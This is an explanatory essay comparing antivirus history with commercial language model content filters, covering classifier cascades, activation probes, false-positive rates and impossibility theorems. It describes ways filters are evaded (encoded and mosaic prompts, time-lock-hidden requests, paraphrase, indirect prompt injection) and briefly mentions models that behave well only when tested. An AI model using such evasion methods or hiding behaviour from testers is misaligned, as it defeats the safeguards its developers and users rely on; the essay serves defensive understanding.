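# What the history of antivirus software predicts for commercial language model content filters

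## What antivirus products and content filters do

Antivirus software looks for hostile programs (malware) on a computer and stops them from running. The first products appeared in the late 1980s, when viruses spread between machines on floppy disks. A content filter does a related job for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It runs alongside the model, checks users' requests, the model's answers or the model's internal signals, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful.

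Antivirus products and content filters are both detectors, and both face opponents who adapt. A malware author whose program is caught can rewrite it and try again, and a user whose request is blocked can look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Antivirus companies have faced such opponents for four decades and filter builders for only a few years, so the history of antivirus software is a natural source of predictions about filters. How much it can predict depends on how similar the two kinds of detector are.

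### A file's path through an antivirus product

Antivirus software scans a downloaded program when the file is saved and again when it is opened. According to Rutgers University's course notes on malware, the scanner usually first lets through software with a valid seal from a trusted publisher, then compares everything else with its database of signatures. A signature is a stored pattern, traditionally a sequence of bytes, that identifies a known malicious program or a family of them. A modern database holds millions of signatures. A match is enough to classify the file as malicious, and the product can also name the malware.

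A file that matches no known malware may still be malware that nobody has catalogued yet, so the scanner next gives it a heuristic score. It adds points for suspicious features, such as encrypted sections, an odd starting point, or a set of imported functions that together would let the program read the keyboard, hide its windows and send data over the network. If the total passes a threshold, the product treats the file as suspicious. Many legitimate programs also compress or scramble their own code, so lowering the threshold to catch more malware will also stop more legitimate programs.

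Suspicious files go on to emulation, in which the product runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of a computer, and records which files it touches and which machines it contacts. Attackers can rewrite a program's bytes in each copy without changing its effect, a trick malware authors call polymorphism. This helps them avoid signatures but does not help much against emulation, because ransomware still has to find and encrypt files. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful while inside one, so products also monitor programs as they run on the real machine and send doubtful samples to the vendor's servers for heavier analysis.

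If the product judges a file malicious, it typically moves the file into quarantine, a locked store where the file cannot run but the user can restore it if the judgment was wrong. Meanwhile, the vendor's analysts run new samples in their own sandboxes, pick out byte sequences that seem unique to each, and send these to customers in an update. Until the update arrives, customers depend on the later stages.

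### A request's path through a hosted model

Most people use large language models that run on the developer's servers, and the filters run there too. An input classifier, a smaller AI model trained to recognise dangerous requests, can check a request before the main model answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired one of these with a second classifier that checked the answer as the main model produced it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Such checks now also cover files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's help page for its Claude Fable models.

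The main model may still refuse a request that passes the input check, because the developer has trained it to decline certain tasks. This trained refusal is part of the model, so it does not count as a content filter, but outsiders can easily confuse the two. In Anthropic's programming interface, both end the answer with the same "refusal" code, and a separate field identifies the classifier if one was responsible. A tester who counts refusals without reading that field measures both defenses together. OpenAI deliberately trains the two separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, explains that separate training makes the layers of its biology safeguards less likely to fail together.

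A third kind of check reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while composing an answer. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Probes need almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated, for example, that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. Google runs probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini, according to *Building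 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). When OpenAI's activation classifiers flag an answer, the system pauses it on the user's screen while a second check confirms or clears the flag.

The output classifier comes last. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that reading answers in isolation was a weakness, since an answer can look innocent without the question. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads the question and answer together. It cost 50% more to run, which they offset by putting a probe in front of it. In a month of real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the exchange classifier. The final score for those exchanges weighted the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, at roughly a fortieth of the cost of running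 the exchange classifier on everything. In OpenAI's cascade for Astra, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower "safety reasoner" then classifies the answer using a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

Antivirus products and language model filters both run a quick test on everything and a more compute-intensive one on whatever looks suspicious. This makes sense because almost all the traffic is harmless and users are waiting for it. A match in the quick antivirus test can be conclusive, because a signature identifies a particular program that an analyst has already examined, whereas the quick stages at Anthropic and OpenAI only flag traffic as suspicious. The closest equivalent to signatures in language model filters is the list of forbidden words and patterns that some cloud platforms let customers write.

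Antivirus products and content filters also differ in what happens after they flag something. Content filters block some flagged requests. For others, Anthropic's Fable models fall back to a less capable model, which as of late 2026 is Claude Opus 5 for biology and Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Antivirus has no close equivalent, because users have no use for a weaker version of a suspicious file. Model developers also review accounts and sometimes ban them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists much the same layers: model training, safeguards while the model runs, and account enforcement afterwards.

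### Developers' filters and separate guardrails

The model's developer owns everything in that pipeline and can fit different filters to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of trusted partners access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards.

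A company that builds a service on another company's model can add a guardrail product. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* distinguishes built-in filters that customers cannot configure from content filters whose thresholds they can set. Google Cloud also sells Model Armor, which works with models on other companies' clouds and screens for both jailbreaks and malware, so one product already combines content filtering with malware scanning. A company with engineers can instead run an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text under a written policy the company supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

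Guardrail products tend to cover many kinds of problems, including hate speech, leaked personal data and insults to the customer's brand. Model developers' strictest filters focus on a few subjects where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A good score for one kind of filter is therefore weak evidence of how well the other works.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a filter sees 10,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile. The counts are invented.

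| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile requests | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 |

The detection rate is the share of hostile items that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even with a false positive rate this low, more than half of the 189 blocked requests were harmless, because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is hostile, is only 1% in this example. It may be far lower in real traffic.

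Neither rate means much without the other, because a vendor can usually improve one by moving the threshold and worsening the other. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports counts from early 2025 for three unnamed cloud platforms. It comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells AI security products. Unit 42 set each platform's guardrails to their strictest level and sent it 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. The first platform's input filter blocked 1 harmless prompt and 65 malicious ones. The third blocked 114 malicious prompts but also 131 harmless ones, 95 of them questions about mathematics. The second blocked 112 malicious prompts and only 6 harmless ones, so some of the difference between products is quality rather than strictness.

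For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately moved the threshold so that the classifiers also block requests that are probably benign. This "safety margin" means a harmful request must be better disguised to get through. According to Anthropic's launch figures, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions ran without a fallback, so fallbacks could have occurred in nearly one session in twenty. Cunningham and colleagues measured one refusal in 2,000 exchanges on an earlier model. Sessions and exchanges are different units and the filters cover different subjects, but much of the gap probably reflects the choice of threshold.

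Unit 42 ran a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without watching how the defense responds. Its 123 malicious prompts came from a public collection, and all of them had worked before on some model. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and revises the attack until it works. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against both kinds of attack, with the production filters switched off so that only the trained refusals counted. On the static set, Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. OpenAI warns that the prompts were built to defeat the earlier models, so Sol's low score partly reflects that targeting. Astra's high score calls for the same caution, because nobody had yet built a set of prompts around its weak points.

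OpenAI uses a stricter measure for adaptive attackers, under which the model succeeds only if it withstands all *n* attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a good attacker learns from failures, which makes defense harder.

### Who the opponent is

Antivirus users and vendors both want to get rid of malware, and the attacker is an outsider. A user can still be tricked into helping the attacker, for example by entering the administrator password for a Trojan (malware disguised as useful software).

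A misuse filter guards against the product's own users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the aim as keeping "threat actors" away from dangerous capabilities, and treats misalignment, where the model itself is the source of the danger, as a separate problem. The filter cannot identify in advance which users are threat actors, so it inspects everyone the same way.

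A virus writer can buy a scanner and test against it at home, where the vendor can't see the attempts or charge for them. Someone attacking a hosted filter has to send every attempt to the provider's servers, usually from an account that the provider can restrict or close. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any answer begins, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

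The second change hurts the defender. Ransomware is unwelcome on nearly anyone's computer, but the same biology question can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Even a careful reading of the text can't establish who is asking. When the filter wrongly blocks a researcher, she loses an answer to protect strangers, whereas an antivirus customer tolerates false alarms for her own protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by vetting people as well as text, and they apply looser filters to users whose work they have verified.

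Filters against prompt injection are much more like antivirus software. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) starts with a user who asks an AI agent to summarise her latest emails. If one of those emails contains instructions written for the agent, an outsider may be able to take over the task. OpenAI calls this an indirect injection, and reserves "direct" for a user who tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is willing to be protected, the attacker is a stranger, and the malicious content arrives from outside, like an infected attachment. The history of antivirus software should therefore apply to these filters with the least adjustment.

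### Earlier comparisons with computer security

Other writers have already held language model safety up against computer security. The most developed attempt comes from Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, who draw six analogies. Three concern attackers:

- Prompt injection resembles memory corruption, in which an attacker's data overwrites parts of a program's memory. In both cases the system has no firm boundary between data and commands.
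- The search for jailbreaks resembles the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that the defender has never seen.
- Safety training resembles the patching of internet routing, because in both cases engineers added security to a design that had none.

The other three concern the model's own conduct. Reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, resembles a network operator announcing false routes to capture traffic. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested resembles malware that stays inactive inside an analyst's virtual machine. Where a failure would be catastrophic, Williams-King and colleagues want formal methods, which engineers use to get mathematical guarantees about how critical software behaves.

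They predict that it will be hard to keep control of models over the long run and to specify rewards that capture what people actually want. Their other prediction, which applies directly to filters, is that attackers will keep winning until defenders have more principled defenses. A new jailbreak is a piece of text that a blogger can write, while a new defense takes research and retraining and often fails against the next attack. They argue that defenders will lose any arms race under these conditions unless heavy early investment makes defense easier relative to attack. They compare the problem to memory safety, where decades of patching C and C++ programs achieved little and the lasting fix was to write in languages that rule out the errors.

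Two things limit how far this applies to filters. Williams-King and colleagues were writing about safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to refuse, and a separate filter may have different economics. Their favourite example is also memory errors, which programmers can prevent by switching to a language where they cannot occur. There is no obvious equivalent for a filter that must work out what a text would help someone do.

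Antivirus software is the closest analogue to a content filter. Both are commercial detectors that sort an endless stream of items made by strangers, miss some harmful items and flag some harmless ones, and need constant updates. Antivirus is not among the six analogies, and malware comes up only in the one about virtual machines. But antivirus has decades of measured outcomes for detectors, which the memory corruption analogy lacks. Vendors never found a principled cure for malware, and people kept using their products. Rutgers University describes the realistic goal of malware defense as making attacks "expensive, slow, and risky enough" that most attackers go elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI now describe their filters in nearly the same terms. Both expect that some jailbreaks will always exist and aim to make them difficult to find.

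## Proofs that no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wrote an experimental virus in November 1983. The following year, before there was an antivirus industry, he proved that perfect virus detection is impossible. Since 2023, other researchers have proved similar theorems about content filters. Vendors have sold antivirus software for almost four decades despite Cohen's theorem, so a proof of this kind does not make a detector useless. Whether such a proof is of practical use to someone building a filter depends on the theorem.

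### Cohen's contradiction

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) is only a few lines long:

1. Suppose someone has a procedure D that takes any program, always finishes, and correctly returns "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program, CV, that contains a copy of D and runs it on CV itself.
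3. Make CV infect other programs if D returns "not a virus", and do nothing if D returns "virus".
4. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects other programs, so it is one. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

The proof assumes only that programs can run other programs and that D must handle every program. Problems like this, for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, are called undecidable. Cohen argued that detecting viruses by monitoring their behaviour is undecidable too. A compiler meets the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but it does this only on certain inputs, so the monitor would have to classify the inputs correctly.

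CV is not much of a threat in practice. If a scanner flags it, CV never infects anything, so the scanner has made one false positive on a program nobody wants.

Cohen also believed that some detector could catch any particular virus, even though no detector could catch them all. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) gives the example of a virus that marks infected files with a fixed first line. A scanner can look for that line, and the virus's author can then change it. David Chess and Steve White of IBM showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that Cohen was wrong about viruses that rewrite themselves. Their virus can replace one of its subroutines with other code when it spreads. For any detector, some possible copy of the virus therefore contains that detector, runs it on itself, and spreads only if the result is "clean".

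Chess and White described a single virus that defeats every detector, while Cohen's proof needs a new program for each one. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents both as classic results. Chess and White's proof allows a detector to mistake other viruses for theirs, but not to flag clean programs. If it could flag clean programs, the theorem would fail, because a detector that flagged every program would catch every copy of the virus.

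### The cost of certainty

Real computers have finite memory and real files have finite length, so strict undecidability does not apply to them. In 2003, Spinellis studied the more realistic problem of recognising the mutations of one known virus of limited length. If the virus contains a fixed pattern of length *M*, a standard search algorithm can find it in a program of length *N* in at most *N* + *M* steps. If the virus mutates, Spinellis proved, reliable identification is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. A quick method for one of these problems would give a quick method for all of them.

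The proof embeds a logic problem in a virus. The problem, called satisfiability, is to determine whether a formula with *N* true-or-false variables has any combination of values that makes it true. Each copy of the virus carries the formula, a counter and a flag. When the virus copies itself, it reads the counter's binary digits as values for the variables, turns the flag on if those values make the formula true, and adds one to the counter.

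For the formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀", the settings for counter values 0 and 1 fail. At 2, *x*₁ is true and *x*₀ is false, so the formula holds and the virus turns the flag on. After four generations the virus has tried every setting. If a detector could always tell quickly whether a copy with the flag on and the counter at its maximum belongs to this virus's family, it could also solve satisfiability quickly.

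The theorem rules out a fast, reliable detector only if P ≠ NP. This widely believed but unproved conjecture is that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A satisfiability algorithm that was faster than trying every setting of the variables, but still slower than polynomial time, would make such detection faster without affecting the theorem.

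Spinellis also pointed out an easy way around the result. A scanner could flag every program with this virus's general structure, regardless of the values of its flag and counter. The scan would take time proportional to the program's length, and it would sometimes wrongly flag a program that almost no legitimate user has. Spinellis thought users would accept this as "good enough". He worried, though, that more mutation might eventually mean scanners had to either miss real viruses or flag many legitimate files.

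Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including recognising when a program unpacks hidden code and finding behaviour that waits for a trigger. Wang (2012), in *Using Mobile Agent Results to Create Hard-To-Detect Computer Viruses*, instead designed viruses that are hard to recognise as long as a cryptographic assumption holds. The strongest results about language model filters also rely on cryptography.

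### Filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied an argument like Cohen's to language models. They started from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Language models read and write programs, so a filter that must judge a program by what it would do, rather than by how it is written, faces an undecidable problem. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this does not technically apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are finite, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem remains hard.

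Glukhov and colleagues' next argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a filter allows some answers and forbids others. A code could match forbidden texts with allowed ones, and a model that follows instructions could write in that code. The user would receive an allowed text and translate it back into the forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues require a filter to treat a coded text as forbidden whenever the recipient can decode it into a forbidden one. The filter cannot determine which codes a user has, so it must either allow everything or forbid everything.

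The proof depends mainly on that requirement, because under it any sentence might be forbidden text in code. An attacker who does not know the answer in advance would also struggle to design a code that makes the answer look ordinary. General-purpose encryption produces gibberish, which a filter can block. The theorem also assumes that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that it does not cover filters that read the question and answer together, and that they did not consider methods that use the model's internal signals. Anthropic's exchange classifier is in the first group, and the activation probes at Anthropic and Google are in the second.

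Glukhov and colleagues' third argument, about what they call mosaic prompts, is harder to rebut. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something the filter would have blocked. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination, however accurately it judges each piece. The user must already know how the pieces fit together, though. For example, a user could assemble any text from a model that outputs single letters, but only if she already knew the text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Model developers already use account reviews and user vetting, which fit that advice.

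### A filter weaker than its model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it guards. The filter has to use less computing power than the model, or it would add too much delay and expense. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request behind a calculation that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

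The calculation is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create and slow to solve. The creator multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder on dividing by *n* after squaring *r* a total of *t* times. Cryptographers believe that anyone who does not know *p* and *q* has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra processors would not help much. The creator does know them, so she can first reduce the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which makes the calculation short. With toy values of *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give 16. The shortcut reduces 2^10 to 24 modulo 40, and 2^24 mod 55 is also 16. With realistic values, *t* can be enormous while the shortcut stays quick.

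An attacker can encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and disguise the puzzle and the encrypted request as random digits. Language models use random digits to choose each word, so the attacker can have one write an ordinary-looking prompt using the disguised digits instead. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The prompt contains no gibberish for a filter to block, and a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot reliably tell the prompt from an innocent one.

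The theorem needs three conditions:

- **Cryptography.** Time-lock puzzles must exist. The 2025 proof relied on repeated squaring, so a fast way to factor large numbers would break it. The later version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, also accepts other time-lock puzzles, including some built on lattice problems that may resist quantum computers. It additionally assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions and the proof would fail.
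- **A large gap in computing power.** Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the running times as *t* for the model and *t*^*ε* for the filter, where *ε* is a constant between 0 and 1.
- **A cooperative model.** Ball and colleagues prove that some model exists which decodes the hidden request. They do not prove that any particular commercial model would.

Ball and colleagues defend the last condition by arguing that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a regulator or guardrail vendor who promises to make any model safe without looking inside it, but it is weaker against a developer who builds both the model and the filter, since that filter only has to work for one model. They also warn that weaknesses that look contrived can lead to real attacks. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw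 in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed theoretical.

The 2025 paper also describes attacks that defeat stronger filters, including any that run in polynomial time. In these attacks, the model helps the attacker because it shares a secret with her or has a public key she can use. The model itself has then been sabotaged, which is a different problem from misuse by outsiders.

Checking answers avoids the main theorem, because a model that has decoded a harmful request may answer it in plain language. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It assumes harm that neither the model nor the filter can assess, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a biological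 weapon are probably closer to the easy case, although the same biology can serve legitimate research.

### Evidence from working filters

Ball and colleagues also tested two small open filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts in five different ways, Llama Guard let through 66% to 88%, depending on the encoding. ShieldGemma let through 87% to 92% for four of the encodings and 78% for the fifth.

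The rise for Llama Guard fits the theory, since the filter had to recognise text that it could not easily read. The misses on unencoded prompts are weaker evidence. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, more than two of the three models that Ball and colleagues paired it with, so having less computing power than those two models cannot explain the misses. Poor training is a more likely cause. Better training might fix these misses and some of those on encoded prompts, because the encodings were simple and far easier to undo than a time-lock puzzle.

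In 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the theorem, got encoded requests past the defenses of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) attributes their success to filters too weak to decode the requests. Ball and colleagues describe the same attack as defeating safety training inside the models. If they are right, the attack is evidence about trained refusal, not filters. Fairoze told Quanta Magazine that the attack did not use "any actual cryptography", so it does not show that the theorem's construction works on a commercial model.

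### From worst cases to real traffic

These theorems concern guarantees. Cohen's proof shows that every detector must be wrong about some program. It must be wrong about infinitely many, because an engineer could correct a finite number of errors with a list of exceptions. But those programs can still be a negligible share of the files that people download. The theorem applies equally to a scanner that misses half of all malware and one that misses a millionth of it.

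The theorems also don't help a customer choose between filters. None of the three cloud platforms that Unit 42 tested can judge meaning perfectly, but one of them missed far more malicious prompts than the other two. Most of the theorems also don't establish how much work an attacker needs to find a gap, so that has to be measured by experiment. Ball and colleagues do show that the hidden prompt takes little work to make, but only for a model built to decode it.

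Given his proof, Cohen suggested accepting some missed viruses and false alarms in order to catch many viruses. He expected attackers who learned a detector's threshold to stay below it, but thought that doing so could still slow a virus's spread. The only provably safe policy he found was isolation, in which users share nothing. Glukhov and colleagues describe an equivalent for language models, in which the system accepts only pre-approved inputs and outputs and the model becomes something like a large lookup table. Few customers would pay for a computer or a language model with these restrictions.

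*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Developers can enforce some policies exactly, but they cannot promise perfection in general, even with a language model as the guard. The paper recommends that developers instead state a tolerated error rate, which customers can test, for a specified mix of use and a specified adversary.

For filter builders, the work on computing power is more useful than the work on undecidability. Nobody can engineer around Cohen's theorem, and antivirus vendors never had to. But developers decide how much computing power a filter gets, and the proof by Ball and colleagues shows that a filter with little computing power is likely to fail on requests that the model can decipher but the filter can't. Antivirus scanners have the same weakness when they run a suspicious program in an emulator for a limited time.

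Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but their theorem does not fully support this. By the rule of thumb behind Anthropic's figures, a classifier with 4 billion parameters does about a seventh as much arithmetic per token as a model with 27 billion. The theorem applies only when the gap is much larger. If *ε* were one half, for example, and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took fewer than about a million.

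However, users can widen the gap, because a model may spend thousands of tokens working on a short prompt that the input filter reads only once. A bigger input filter would help a little, but checking again after the model has done the work is probably more efficient. An output classifier can do this, and so can a probe, with very little extra computation.

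## Changing an attack's form while keeping its effect

Virus writers got past scanners by changing a virus's bytes while keeping its behaviour the same. They did this without time-lock puzzles or programs that contain their own detectors. Whenever antivirus companies found a countermeasure, virus writers changed the bytes more thoroughly. People who want a harmful answer from a language model can similarly change the wording of a request while keeping its effect.

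### From fixed code to mutation engines

The first file viruses copied themselves exactly, so early scanners needed only one signature for each virus. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains that scanners became fast enough to use by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. This was enough to catch nearly all viruses, because most attached themselves to the start or end of a program and were shorter than 4 kilobytes.

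Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs, and each copy uses a new key. Nachenberg illustrates this with the word VIRUS, which becomes WJSVT when each letter moves forward one place and XKTWU when each moves two. The body looks different in every copy, but the decryption routine, which the processor has to be able to read, stays the same. Analysts took their signatures from that routine. The routine was short, so the signatures were too, which made them more likely to match innocent programs by chance. Nachenberg's company, Symantec, added a second check, in which the scanner tried to undo the encryption with a few common methods and examine the body.

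Polymorphic viruses, which appeared from about 1990, also got rid of the fixed decryption routine. A polymorphic virus carries a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryption routine for each copy, using different instructions to do the same job. The more complex engines could write too many routines for anyone to list. At first, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each engine. Each program took a trained researcher days or months to write, slowed the scanner down, and caused false alarms because some legitimate code looks like a decryption routine.

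*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) measured how much variety polymorphic engines produce. Shellcode is a small program that an attacker injects through a software flaw. The researchers put one piece of shellcode through each of six engines 10,000 times and scored the variety of the decryption routines, with random bytes scoring 1. The best engine scored 0.91 and the worst 0.07. An engine that scored 0.63 still left the same nine bytes in every copy, which is enough for a signature. The researchers also searched for ten-byte sequences that rewrite nearby memory, as a decryption routine does. After several weeks they had found about two million, with no sign that they were close to finding them all.

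"On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode" (2007) concluded that defenders would do better to model normal traffic than malicious code. Its evidence is stronger for the long run than for the polymorphic engines of that time, several of which left obvious traces. The advice is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because people ask a general-purpose language model about almost anything, whereas a company's web server receives a fairly narrow range of normal requests.

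### Letting the virus decrypt itself

The polymorphic viruses of the 1990s had one weakness that a better mutation engine could not fix. A virus had to decrypt its body before it could do anything, and the body was the same in every copy. Antivirus companies exploited this with generic decryption, which Nachenberg describes roughly as follows:

1. Load the suspicious program into an emulator.
2. Run it from its first instruction. If it is infected, the decryption routine usually starts straight away.
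3. At regular intervals, search the parts of the simulated memory that the program has changed for known signatures.
4. Stop when a signature matches or when the time allowed for this program runs out.

The virus decrypts itself, however complicated the encryption is. The scanner then matches a signature against the unchanging body, so it can identify the exact strain and is much less likely to flag a harmless program.

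It is hard to decide when to stop emulating a program. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses. At that rate, scanning a disk with 1,000 programs would take about three and a half days. If the emulator stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could evade it by starting with instructions that do nothing. Almost every program on a typical computer is clean, so the emulator spends nearly all its time on clean files.

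Generic decryption was still a large improvement. Ször and Ferrie (2001), in *Hunting for Metamorphic*, wrote that a scanner with an emulator looked "like it was on steroids". Nachenberg reported that with it, researchers could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while the virus's author might have spent weeks or months on the mutation engine. He thought the polymorphic problem was under control for the time being but warned that some viruses would escape detection, such as those using instructions that worked only on an older processor than the one the emulator imitated. Emulating every program once for each of 20 processor types would have made the scanner too slow to use.

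Once emulators could wait for a virus to decrypt itself, stronger encryption no longer helped attackers much. They did better by keeping the virus from decrypting itself inside an emulator. According to Rutgers University, malware may now do this by timing certain operations, looking for traces of a virtual machine, waiting for hours or days, or doing nothing until a person has clicked through several windows. All of these rely on some difference between the test run and a real one. Defenders can make the test more realistic, but they can't run every file for days.

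### Code without a fixed body

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body for each copy, so an emulator has no constant body to uncover. Generic decryption depends on there being one. Rutgers University compares the engines that do the rewriting to compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor.

Antivirus researchers had several partial answers. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) discusses a virus called Regswap, whose copies still shared some code across generations, and recommends signatures that can match half a byte. Variants of another virus, Zmorph, decrypted themselves one instruction at a time and rebuilt the virus on the stack, a region of memory, so emulators had to monitor the stack too. *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* proposes simplifying programs with methods borrowed from compilers, such as deleting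 instructions that have no effect. If two copies differ only in such instructions, simplifying both should make them more alike. Scanners could do this before emulation or instead of it.

Most malware authors used packers instead of writing a metamorphic engine, because packers were easier to get. A packer compresses or scrambles a program and attaches a small routine that restores it when it runs. Legitimate software companies use packers too, so a scanner can't simply block every packed file. Two different packers turn the same malware into two different sequences of bytes. Later, attackers moved the mutation engine onto their own servers, which could build a new variant for each victim who downloaded the malware. An analyst who catches one variant has a single sample and no engine to study.

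The number of samples has risen enormously since the 1990s. Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then the main operating system for PCs, as of November 1996. The German testing institute AV-TEST found 143 million new samples in 2014, or more than 390,000 a day, according to Security Affairs. AV-TEST's *Malware* page still gives the figure it was giving in July 2022, over 450,000 a day, which includes unwanted programs that are not strictly malware. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky reports in *The number of the year* that it detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. At these rates, as many samples appear in about half an hour as there were DOS viruses in Nachenberg's 1996 count.

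These are counts of files, so they are a poor measure of how many new kinds of malware people write. One author with a mutation engine can produce thousands of samples in an afternoon. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only briefly, as one would expect if attackers discard each variant after using it. The daily count has grown slowly since 2014, although different companies count different things. Attackers may have little reason to produce more variants once they have more than anyone can examine by hand.

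### One meaning in 1,024 sentences

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary language. Here is a harmless sentence with ten places where the writer can choose between two words or phrases:

Please (quickly/promptly) (send/post) the (big/large) (parcel/package) to my (mother/mum) (before/ahead of) (noon/midday) (since/because) her (flight/plane) (leaves/departs) at two.

The choices are independent, so the sentence has 2^10, or 1,024, versions, all with the same meaning. A filter that stores one version and looks for exact matches will miss the other 1,023. Twenty such choices would give more than a million versions, and thirty would give more than a billion.

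The filter could instead store a pattern that accepts either option at each of the ten places. That would catch all 1,024 versions, but it would fail if someone used a third word or moved the mention of the flight to the start of the sentence. The filter could also look only for the words that never change, such as "to my" and "at two". Those words appear in many other messages, so it would raise false alarms, as the short signatures for encrypted viruses did.

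A meaning-based classifier is meant to recognise an urgent request to send a parcel, whatever the wording. If it works, it also covers translations and phrasings that nobody has thought of, but it lacks the certainty of an exact match. If it misclassifies 1% of the versions, about ten of the 1,024 will get through, and an attacker needs to find only one.

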